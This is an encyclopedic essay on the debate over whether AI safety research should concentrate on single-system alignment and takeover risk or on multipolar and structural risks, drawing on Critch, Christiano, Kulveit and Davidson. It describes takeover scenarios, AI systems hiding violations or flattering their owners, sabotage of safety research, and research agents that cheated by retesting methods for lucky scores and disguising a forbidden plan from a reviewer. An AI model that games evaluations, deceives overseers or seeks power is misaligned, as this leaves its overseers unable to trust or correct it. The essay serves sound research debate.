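# Defenses of concentrating AI safety effort on single-system alignment and takeover risk

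## What is being defended, and the terms of the dispute

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of its technical work concerns how to make a single AI system do what its developers or users intend, so that it does not deceive them or seize power. Critics, several of them safety researchers, hold that this focus neglects dangers that arise when many AI systems, firms and states interact. Defenders have answered in papers, interviews and long forum exchanges, and how good their answers are depends largely on what each side is claiming.

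The dispute is over where new AI safety researchers should work. Someone with a new doctorate in machine learning who wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe could join a team that looks for signs of deception in a model. She could also study how automated companies might bargain with one another, or how citizens could keep influence over a state that no longer needs their labour. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), Anthropic's Alignment Science team writes that it often meets people who want to reduce catastrophic risk but struggle to see which technical work would do so.

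### The basic terms

A system has *intent alignment* if it is trying to do what the person or body it serves wants it to do. Paul Christiano, who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a definition along these lines in an interview with Daniel Filan. An AI bookkeeper that makes an arithmetic mistake while trying to do what its firm wants is still intent aligned, but one that hides losses because reassuring reports earned high ratings in training is not. *Single-system alignment*, or single-single alignment, is intent alignment of one AI system with one person or organisation, such as the bookkeeper with the firm that uses it.

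An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that advanced AI agents would have great power, and that those with the wrong objectives could, by default, gain from taking control away from people. Christiano described the intermediate steps to Filan. People delegate most cognitive work to AI systems because nothing else is as efficient. It is then as if there were ten bad employees for every human being, some of them running the armies that matter. By the time people want to undo the delegation, they have no comparably efficient replacements, and the systems are strong enough to stop them.

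*Multipolar risk* is danger from the interaction of several powerful AI systems or their owners, none of them in overall control. In a small example, trading algorithms belonging to competing firms together produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Andrew Critch, a leading critic of the focus on single systems, described a larger, hypothetical example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He called it the production web, a network of automated companies that ends up running without human input.

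*Structural risk* is danger that comes from incentives, competition and institutions, without any one system or person being clearly at fault. The standard example is the European railway network of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pressed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. *Power concentration* means that a small group of humans gains extreme control with the help of AI. For example, a ruler could replace soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, with obedient machines. Every system in such a case can be perfectly aligned with its owner, and the danger comes from that obedience.

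Takeover, like the other dangers, can involve many AI systems. Christiano asked Filan to picture 10 billion humans alongside something like 100 billion human-level AI systems. In his default picture of failure, humans slowly lose track of what is going on, like a rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything. The critics describe a similar outcome with a different cause. In Christiano's story the systems are not trying to do what people want, while in the critics' stories humans lose control even though each system may serve its owner tolerably well.

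### Two ways of sorting the risks

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and David Krueger treated the relation between people and AI as delegation and classified cases by how many humans and how many AI systems were involved, giving the number of humans first.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: a firm and its AI bookkeeper | Single/multi: a firm that directs a fleet of AI agents |
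| **Many human stakeholders** | Multi/single: several governments that share control of one system | Multi/multi: rival firms' trading algorithms in one market |

A "single stakeholder" can be an institution if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger left open when that condition holds. In their account, delegation goes well when humans can still understand what the system will do, convey instructions to it, and regain control when understanding and instruction fail, for example by shutting it down.

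Critch and Krueger judged in 2020 that most of the technical work people cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk concerned single/single delegation. They worried that a world with one stakeholder and one system would not last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share of control and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that have seen what it can do will try to build their own. They called this the multiplicity thesis. One of their scenarios shows why it might matter for safety. Group A deploys a system that lacks one key ability, and Group B independently releases an open-source algorithm. A's system learns of the algorithm, acquires the ability and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop, though neither group had built the resulting system alone or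 tested it.

Critch and Krueger did not claim to know how a multi/multi world would turn out. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful precedent, since it banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cited the flash crash and the First World War, in which commanders' tactics lagged behind the machine gun and mustard gas, as warnings. They made the value judgement that it is wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs the answers. This is weaker than claiming that multi/multi failure is the most likely route to catastrophe, and it does not specify how many researchers the preparation requires.

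The other scheme sorts risks by cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that analysts had come to divide risks into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically (a faked video for political disruption), and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended (a self-driving car that misreads the road). They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and proposed a third category, structure. If changing one agent's behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm, misuse or accident describes the case well. If the risk would have stayed about the same with anyone else in that agent's position, the cause is structural. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

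In their account, structure matters in two ways. AI can alter the situation in which people decide. For example, better tracking of submarines and missiles could make a nuclear state fear for its ability to strike back and push even a defensive government to escalate early in a crisis, although no AI system malfunctions and nobody abuses one. Existing pressures can also cause what looks like a technical fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive and feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles.

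The examples vary in quality. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conceded that historians still debate how far the railways caused the war, and said the plausibility of the nuclear scenario remained to be seen. The Uber case is well documented but mixed, since an engineer who left the brake on might have saved the victim without any change in the market. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who created the Alignment Newsletter, read the terms more strictly in a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He said that "accident" is compatible with blame, as with Boeing and the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By that standard, few real disasters are purely structural, and most mix the categories.

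Single-system alignment falls mainly in the accident category of one scheme and the single/single cell of the other. Critics have found both schemes useful because each gives it a narrow place. But neither scheme measures how much risk lies in each category, and the defenders' case is largely about that.

### Gradual disempowerment

The critics' case had been a set of warnings and stories until *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave it a general mechanism. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly deliver something like what people want. One reason is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The paper puts more weight on a second reason, which is that the systems need people to run. This is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen them run without people. If AI can do the work,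 that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to serve people.

The economic argument starts from wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and payments to labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Companies that keep strict human oversight would fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and income would no longer go mainly to workers. In the milder version, people remain well off but have less say in economic decisions. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford basic necessities.

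Culture has so far depended on people to carry it, which limited how harmful an ideology could become, since a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on cultural material would loosen that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and now even other companies' models fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues grant that the actual harm was small.

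States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could withhold their cooperation. A government that is funded by AI profits and polices its territory with machines has less reason to bargain with its population. The nearest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which draws its income from oil or similar rents and has so few taxpayers that it can largely ignore them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct each other, because fixing a problem in one can move it to another. If a government shares out the profits of AI to replace lost wages, for example, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The paper concludes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". In the paper's view, the drift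 can continue even while every AI system follows the goals that someone has set for it locally.

This argument is weaker evidence against the focus on alignment than the phrase "not sufficient" might suggest. It is theoretical and rests on historical comparison. The paper proposes measures of human influence, such as the share of GDP that goes to AI, but does not yet report values for them. Alignment could be insufficient and still be necessary, or still be the most urgent problem to work on. Defenders also dispute whether a system counts as intent aligned if it meets its local goals while its owner steadily loses influence.

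### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of the focus run together three claims of very different strength:

1. Only alignment matters, and other work does little to prevent an AI catastrophe.
2. Alignment deserves most of the total effort.
3. Alignment deserves the next researcher.

The claim about the next researcher concerns *marginal value*: the good done by one more person or dollar, given the effort already being made. It can come apart from the claim about total effort in either direction. Say the ideal division of a hundred researchers puts seventy on alignment. If ninety already work on it, the next one should do something else, although alignment deserves the larger part. If the ideal were forty and only twenty work on it, the next one should join them, although alignment deserves the smaller part. (The numbers are made up; nobody knows the ideal division.)

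Hardly anyone in the main exchanges defends the claim that only alignment matters. Christiano told Filan that he sees many AI risks besides misalignment, and that the one that scares him most is that humanity's thinking about what it wants might go wrong once machines do much of the thinking. Carl Shulman, in the debate that followed Critch's 2021 post, came closer to the claim about total effort when he wrote that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment seems to eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". But that is a statement about risk, and it supports giving alignment a matching share of effort only if a year of work on alignment reduces the risk at least as much as a year of work on something else.

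Shah makes a careful version of the claim about the next researcher. He compared Critch's scenario with a similar one told as a failure of intent alignment, and found that coordination failure and alignment failure each made the catastrophe much more plausible. Without either one, the story would be hard to believe. He guessed that "on the current margin, for technical research in particular, holding all else equal", work on intent alignment does more good. He added that for any given person this difference matters less than which topic interests them more, and he later told Critch that their conversations had persuaded him the question was not that important to settle. His guess was about the margin in 2021, and it may no longer hold because the field has grown and changed since.

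Critch disagreed mainly about where additional effort should go. He complained that when he said alignment was not the most valuable thing to work on at the margin, people misheard him as telling them to stop working on it. He wanted newcomers to know that alignment "isn't the only game in town" when almost everyone worried about extinction worked on it and almost nobody worked on cooperation or multi/multi delegation. He advised that an additional deep-thinking researcher should study how AI-enhanced companies and countries will bargain with and govern one another, because technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want. He said he would change this advice if those companies stopped trying. In the 2021 post, he called interventions on individual agents and interventions on competitive pressure complementary, and both arguably necessary.

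His critics had some reason to think he meant more than that. One replied that telling marginal researchers not to work on alignment is "pretty similar" to telling people not to work on it, and pointed out that Critch had earlier described research on preference learning, a standard alignment topic, as not particularly helpful to existential safety.

Kulveit and colleagues judged in January 2025, without counting researchers, that scenarios of deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover had motivated most work on existential risk from AI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had earlier estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, roughly one for every 300 people working on AI capabilities, but that estimate does not separate researchers working on takeover risk from those working on structural risk.

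### The main defenses

Defenders of the focus have offered six main arguments:

- Alignment has to come first, because nobody can use AI to govern, bargain or protect the public if the AI does not do what anyone wants.
- Aligned systems would help with the remaining dangers, for example by warning governments of an approaching disaster and helping them negotiate a way out.
- Competition would not wear down human control, because looking after human interests would cost very little compared with what an automated economy produces.
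- Takeover accounts for most of the expected harm, because it is likely enough to worry about and would destroy nearly everything of value.
- Structural risks are harder to work on than alignment, and much of the work can wait until the problems are clearer or better tools exist.
- Economists, political scientists, regulators and others already work on structural risks, while few people outside the safety field work on takeover.

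## How aligned a system must be for the arguments to hold

Several of these defenses assume that aligned systems would prevent or repair the dangers critics describe. Whether they would depends on how well aligned they are. Critics and defenders have debated how much alignment is needed mostly by discussing one scenario, in which companies run on AI systems that serve them tolerably well and humanity still dies out.

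### The production web

Critch tells several versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff almost without them. Firms that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and even replaces some chief executives.

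The most automated firms close deals fastest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and together they need nothing from other firms. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would use to follow the firms' activity. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, so nobody can make a legal case that the firms do harm.

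Boards of directors grow unsure whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to appease anyone. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not, gradually run out.

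Critch's variants change who does what, but they end the same way. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, until stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there even if one person wanders off or different people take the lead. He therefore thought that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough to stop the production web.

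### Would aligned systems do this?

Christiano, replying under the post, asked where in the story an aligned system would make the decisions that the outcome depends on. He granted that an aligned firm would also automate, trade and invest as efficiently as it could, but asked why the gains would stop reaching shareholders if the system in charge was trying to benefit them. He also asked why the system would not explain to the board where things were heading, and why, when oxygen ran short, machines that could secure supplies for their factories would not put the same effort into securing air for their owners. Critch had written that the firms' true objectives were large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, and Christiano read this as a plain statement that the firms were misaligned.

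Critch answered by supplying a step that the post had left out. At first the automated chief executive meets with the board regularly, and the board's corrections keep it closer to what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement that would let them all stop. Critch added that antitrust law might prevent such an agreement.

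Christiano did not accept that such a system is aligned. He called keeping someone "locally happy" while drifting further from what they really want "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He would expect this if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine learning systems in charge. He considered a system that behaves well only when people can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to their deaths, a central example of what alignment research tries to avert. He thought the systems in the story knew they could do something much better for their owners and did not care.

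Whether the AI systems in Critch's story are intent aligned depends largely on whether they foresee the disaster. The chief executive warns the board and then follows an explicit order, which looks like good service. If it fails to foresee the disaster, it has made a mistake, like the AI bookkeeper's arithmetic error, and is still intent aligned. But it is hard to believe that systems able to outpace every bank and regulator could overlook the disappearance of the oxygen. If the chief executive does foresee it and is trying to do what the board wants, it would say so plainly, and a board that learned it was about to suffocate would hardly tell the system to carry on. Christiano's objection is therefore strong against the end of the story, but weaker against the middle, where the losses are small and the warned board prefers them to falling behind. How much a group of warned boards could then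 arrange with the help of AI negotiators is a separate question.

Another participant suggested that the two men were picturing different check-ins. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and boards skip the correction for commercial reasons. If the correction takes a large part of the effort that training took, the system was badly misaligned. He guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems grew more capable, and that Critch expected them to stay easy but become too slow to compete. The remedy is to relieve the commercial pressure on the boards in Critch's version, and better alignment in Christiano's.

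The arguments also depend on what a company's AI is aligned with. One commenter pointed out that a firm can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, so a system that faithfully maximises share value may harm every person it nominally serves. Christiano considered the possibility that each system inside a firm is aligned but the firm as a whole is not, though he found little in the post about how that would happen. A 2026 study on Anthropic's alignment blog, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, provides some evidence that it can. It found that teams of AI agents with a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Because the agents were working together, the result is only weak evidence about companies that compete in a market.

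### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch's reply to the charge of misalignment was that Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, while he himself meant a quantity that can rise or fall. Researchers, he argued, will find ways to increase it but not to guarantee that it is perfect, and it is unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one. But:

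0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10^−44

That is about 4 in 10^44, or zero for any practical purpose.

The figure is easiest to read as a probability. Suppose AI systems make a million decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong. On average a hundred go wrong, and the chance that none does is 4 in 10^44. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures are correlated. In the extreme case, all million decisions succeed or fail together, and the chance that all go well is still 0.9999. The calculation also matters for survival only if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If people can find and repair bad decisions, a hundred in a million may be tolerable.

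Critch's story is about degrees of alignment more than chances of failure, so the arithmetic fits it better if each decision erodes alignment slightly. Suppose each unchecked decision preserves 99.99 per cent of the remaining alignment. Half would be gone after about 7,000 decisions. If a check-in after every 1,000 decisions restored the original level, alignment would never fall below about 90 per cent of it. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, but it shows why the dropped check-ins matter so much to Critch's version. He wrote that each board endorsed the gradual loss of alignment while wishing that everyone else would stop allowing it.

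Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought that even a single scale was too simple. He still held that the production web story is risky "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned". If he is right, every improvement in alignment makes that outcome less likely, and thinking in degrees does not weaken the case for working on alignment. Critch's argument holds only if small gaps in alignment do disproportionate damage when systems interact.

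A commenter described how a small gap in alignment could be disastrous for one kind of AI design. In his example, two AI systems each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to control of resources. Training has taught them to play a Nash equilibrium against powerful rivals, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the only equilibrium is ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable, two mostly aligned systems bring about a result that both consider bad. The commenter doubted that advanced systems would work like this, because a system that plans by predicting what people would approve of would choose ruthless competition only if it expected them to approve. He also thought that systems that bargained so badly would be worse at acquiring resources.

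### Kulveit's middle standard

The same disagreement recurred in the debate over gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as very rough notes, Tom Davidson, who researches the risk of AI-enabled coups, argued that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power, which is a different danger. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that this depends on what "misaligned" means. He agreed that the scenario requires misalignment if an aligned system is one that acts on what humanity would want after ideal reflection. But he denied that it requires misalignment by a more ordinary standard, under which an aligned system "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts among those wants without egregious errors.

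Kulveit's main reason was that institutions will have their own AI systems, aligned with the institution rather than with the people nominally in charge. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in taxes and could use the money. It is still named for the king, but he no longer controls it. Kulveit argued that if government AI systems serve the American state in this sense, officials will end up as rubber stamps. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expected the state and its citizens to fight.

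Davidson asked what would make government systems loyal to the state rather than to its officials, and why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. He added that a system loyal to the state should also pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Another commenter objected to the example of the kings because they did not lose their powers quietly. Opponents executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. An AI version of that history would look more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

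Davidson first wrote that if AI systems met Kulveit's standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. A reader pointed out that systems so well aligned would hardly seek power either, so the comparison made little sense. The reader suggested a different meaning, which Davidson confirmed. If gradual disempowerment is a concern only in worlds where AI meets Kulveit's standard, then it worries him much less overall than power-seeking AI does. This is a judgement about which worlds are more dangerous, and it leaves open whether gradual disempowerment could happen under Kulveit's standard.

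One of Kulveit's co-authors argued the point further with a different case. A powerful person might accept a bargain in which he is rich for the next hundred years and his AI then takes over his domain and uses it as it likes. Others would come under pressure to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson thought that this must involve misalignment, since the person could have handed his domain to an AI that went on representing his interests. The co-author disagreed, because people already trade long-term interests for short-term ones. His deeper worry was that safe systems would perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competition could then keep companies from using a solution to alignment even if someone had found one. A defender can accept this and still say that the answer is to develop alignment methods that reduce performance less.

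Critch's automated chief executive might well meet Kulveit's standard for most of the story, since it does what the board asks, warns the board, and gets its approval. At the end it lets the board die, which on any ordinary reading is an egregious error and so fails the standard. The standard therefore allows a long loss of human influence but not extinction, unless the AI serves the company rather than the people on its board.

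### Whether middling alignment would last

Davidson agreed that gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems are somewhat misaligned for a long time without seeking power, but he also doubted that this condition would be stable. If he is right, Kulveit's and Critch's arguments lose much of the range of cases they cover. He argued that during the years in which the disempowerment was supposed to unfold, companies would set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. At that speed, even one million systems would do a hundred million researcher-years of thinking in a single year.

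From there he saw two likely outcomes. Systems that are aligned enough would make some progress on alignment, their successors would be better aligned and make more, and so on. Systems that are too misaligned would make little progress, and if they hid this by sabotaging the research while pretending to be aligned, the danger would be the familiar one of takeover. Critch had raised a similar possibility in 2021, a "basin of convergence" in which sufficiently well-aligned systems move towards perfect alignment, though he doubted that the basin was wide.

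Davidson himself named two possible exceptions. AI systems might pursue the rewards of their training without either caring about alignment or sabotaging it, although he thought people would probably notice. Or companies might know how to build truthful systems but choose not to, because buyers prefer flattery and truthful systems make the seller look bad. He found this second possibility more convincing than he had expected, but he noted that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that this truthfulness may carry over to other cases, and that the companies' own employees would want truthful advice.

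The best evidence on the feedback loop so far comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do a small part of this research on their own. They chose ten failures that have benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before they tried again.

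A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model scored 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by their geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one of them scored zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

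According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception the agents averaged 85 per cent, against 20 per cent for proposals from six experienced researchers. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, since Anthropic puts the lead of Claude's best method over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent. The human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison because of the limits on the human researchers.

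The test closest to Davidson's loop used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. If each generation of models could do this for the next, middling alignment would soon improve.

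That conclusion is less secure for several reasons. The check for damage to a model's abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so some of the gains may have come with a loss of ability. A Claude model was both auditor and judge in the main experiments. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to appear only during agentic work that lasts for days, which would make each experiment slow, and they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Davidson's hundredfold speed of thought would help less if researchers mostly had to wait for experiments.

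A result also failed to carry over in an earlier Anthropic experiment. Nine Claude agents nearly solved a problem about using a weak model to train a stronger one, scoring 0.97 where two human researchers had reached 0.23. The winning method made no statistically significant difference to one of Anthropic's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026).

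The agents' conduct does not fit either of Davidson's outcomes neatly. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent retested the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a reported method. The agents made real progress while a few of them cheated, as one would expect of moderately aligned systems.

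Sabotage, the other side of Davidson's argument, has not shown up in the same way. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance, and that auditors have trouble detecting sabotage.

A more serious difficulty for Davidson is that alignment research could go wrong without sabotage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of the work are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human data would share these flaws, and neither they nor their supervisors would notice the errors. Developers could then collect impressive evidence that a dangerous system is safe. Chen and colleagues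 accept the distinction, and their study also appeared under the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents also still struggle with open-ended research. According to Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* (2026), Sayash Kapoor of Princeton said that the agents he and his colleagues tested gave up promising lines of research too early and ignored outside feedback, although that study covered only two papers.

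The feedback loop therefore has some support where failures are easy to measure, but the failure in the production web is hard to measure. The board judges whether its chief executive is doing well, and it is satisfied. No benchmark compares what the board approves with what it would want if it understood the consequences. Systems could steadily improve on every test researchers have for honesty and resistance to misuse while this gap stayed open. Davidson's argument makes long-lasting middling alignment less likely than Critch and Kulveit assume, but it is weakest for the kind of misalignment their scenarios require.

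The standards in use give different answers about Critch's story:

| Standard of alignment | Who uses it | Does the production web still happen? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is content with each decision, given the competition | Critch, for his automated chief executive | Yes, if boards fail to agree on a slower pace |
| The system does what its owner really wants, even when nobody can check | Christiano | Very unlikely; it would need systems that fail to foresee the disaster |
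| The system does what its developer wants and approves, without egregious errors | Kulveit | Loss of influence can happen; extinction is hard to square with the standard |
| The system is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power | Davidson, for the version he finds distinctive | Possible, if the condition lasts for years |
| The system acts on what humanity would want after ideal reflection | Kulveit, as the demanding extreme | No |

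## The argument that alignment has to come first

Defenders can grant that multipolar and structural risks are serious and still hold that safety researchers should start with alignment, because any cure for the other dangers will depend on it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems will come to do most of the work of monitoring, negotiating and governing.
2. Nobody can trust a misaligned system with that work.
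3. So no remedy for multipolar or structural risk will work without alignment.
4. So alignment has priority.

Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of the computing runs that train new AI models. Checking compliance means reading chip records, electricity use and satellite pictures from hundreds of sites, which is too much for human inspectors, so an AI system does it. The agreement protects nobody if that system hides violations. It may do so because training has taught it to tell the ministry that runs it what the ministry hopes to hear, or because it is seeking power for AI systems and the hidden run would produce an ally.

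Some people who worry a great deal about structural risk accept that alignment has to come first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, divides the task into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. In Phase 2, they have to keep effective control of the future even as AI outperforms them at essentially everything by a growing margin. Mowshowitz expects humanity to lose Phase 2 by default and calls current technical plans "necessary but not sufficient".

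A simpler argument for the same conclusion does not depend on remedies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that rapid AI progress would bring, such as new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and a rush to claim resources in space. It then considers a sceptic's objection that many of these will arise only after superintelligence exists, and that if the superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and the other challenges will not matter. This argument is sound for systems misaligned enough to take over, but it does not cover the moderately misaligned systems in Critch's and Kulveit's scenarios, where people lose influence without a takeover.

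### What a remedy needs from its AI systems

The claim that nobody can trust a misaligned system with this work is too strong. Firms employ accountants they do not fully trust and have auditors check them. In the treaty example, each government could run its own inspector and compare the two reports. The inspectors would not have to be perfectly aligned, as long as they did not fail in the same way. If both run on the same model, they probably share its flaws, which makes the comparison much less useful.

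*The Polarity Problem* applies similar reasoning to the world as a whole. It compares a world with one superintelligence, which has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, to a world with many, 10 per cent of which are aligned. It argues that the second world is better because people would be certain to have some aligned advocates. More generally, it argues that humanity may survive among many systems if a critical mass of them is aligned, even if any given one is not very likely to be.

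Nobody knows whether a tenth of the systems would be a critical mass, since the other nine-tenths might overpower them. The certainty of having some advocates also assumes that developers succeed or fail independently. If they all use the same alignment method, either nearly all the systems will be aligned or nearly none will. Still, if the argument is right, the remedies need enough alignment in enough systems, and more work on alignment beyond that point brings less benefit.

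Alignment with the wrong party is a separate problem. An inspector that is perfectly aligned with one government is of little use to the other, which will assume that it hides its owner's violations. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes three axes of misalignment: how well a system's objective captures what its principal (the person or body that delegates the task) wants, how well the principal can observe and verify what the system does, and whose interests count. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on the others. His example is predictive policing, where a model learns from biased arrest records and the communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected.

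LaCroix concludes that alignment is ultimately a question of governance. His argument is conceptual and mostly concerns systems already in use, so it gives no estimate of how much risk lies on each axis. A defender can correctly reply that single-system alignment covers most of what he says about objectives and observation, and that no joint inspector is possible until somebody knows how to give a system a chosen goal and check that the system has it. But a joint inspector also requires the two governments to agree on the goal, and progress on aligning a system with one owner will not produce that agreement.

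### From "necessary" to "priority"

Even if the remedies do require alignment, it does not follow that an additional researcher should work on it. Air is necessary for life, but people on land do not buy it because it is plentiful.

A simple model shows what is missing. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, and let *s* be the chance that the rest goes well, given that alignment has succeeded. If a failure in either is enough to ruin the outcome, then:

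chance of a good outcome = *a* × *s*

Alignment is necessary in this model, because the chance of a good outcome is zero if *a* is zero, but the same is true of *s*. Raising *a* by one percentage point adds *s* × 0.01 to the chance of a good outcome, and raising *s* by one point adds *a* × 0.01.

| | *a* = 0.8, *s* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.3, *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 0.24 | 0.24 |
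| Gain from one more point of *a* | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Gain from one more point of *s* | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Alignment is equally necessary in both columns, and the chance of a good outcome is the same. The ranking reverses because an extra point raises that chance more when it goes to the weaker factor.

Much of the disagreement between the two sides can be described in terms of *a* and *s*. Critch expects companies to work hard at making their systems do what they want, which suggests a fairly high *a*, but he fears that boards and states will fail to bargain, which means a low *s*. Shulman claims that reasonably effective alignment would eliminate most of the risk, which means a high *s*. Mowshowitz seems to think both are low, since he describes reaching gradual disempowerment as the good scenario. All three could accept that alignment is necessary and still disagree about what the next researcher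 should work on.

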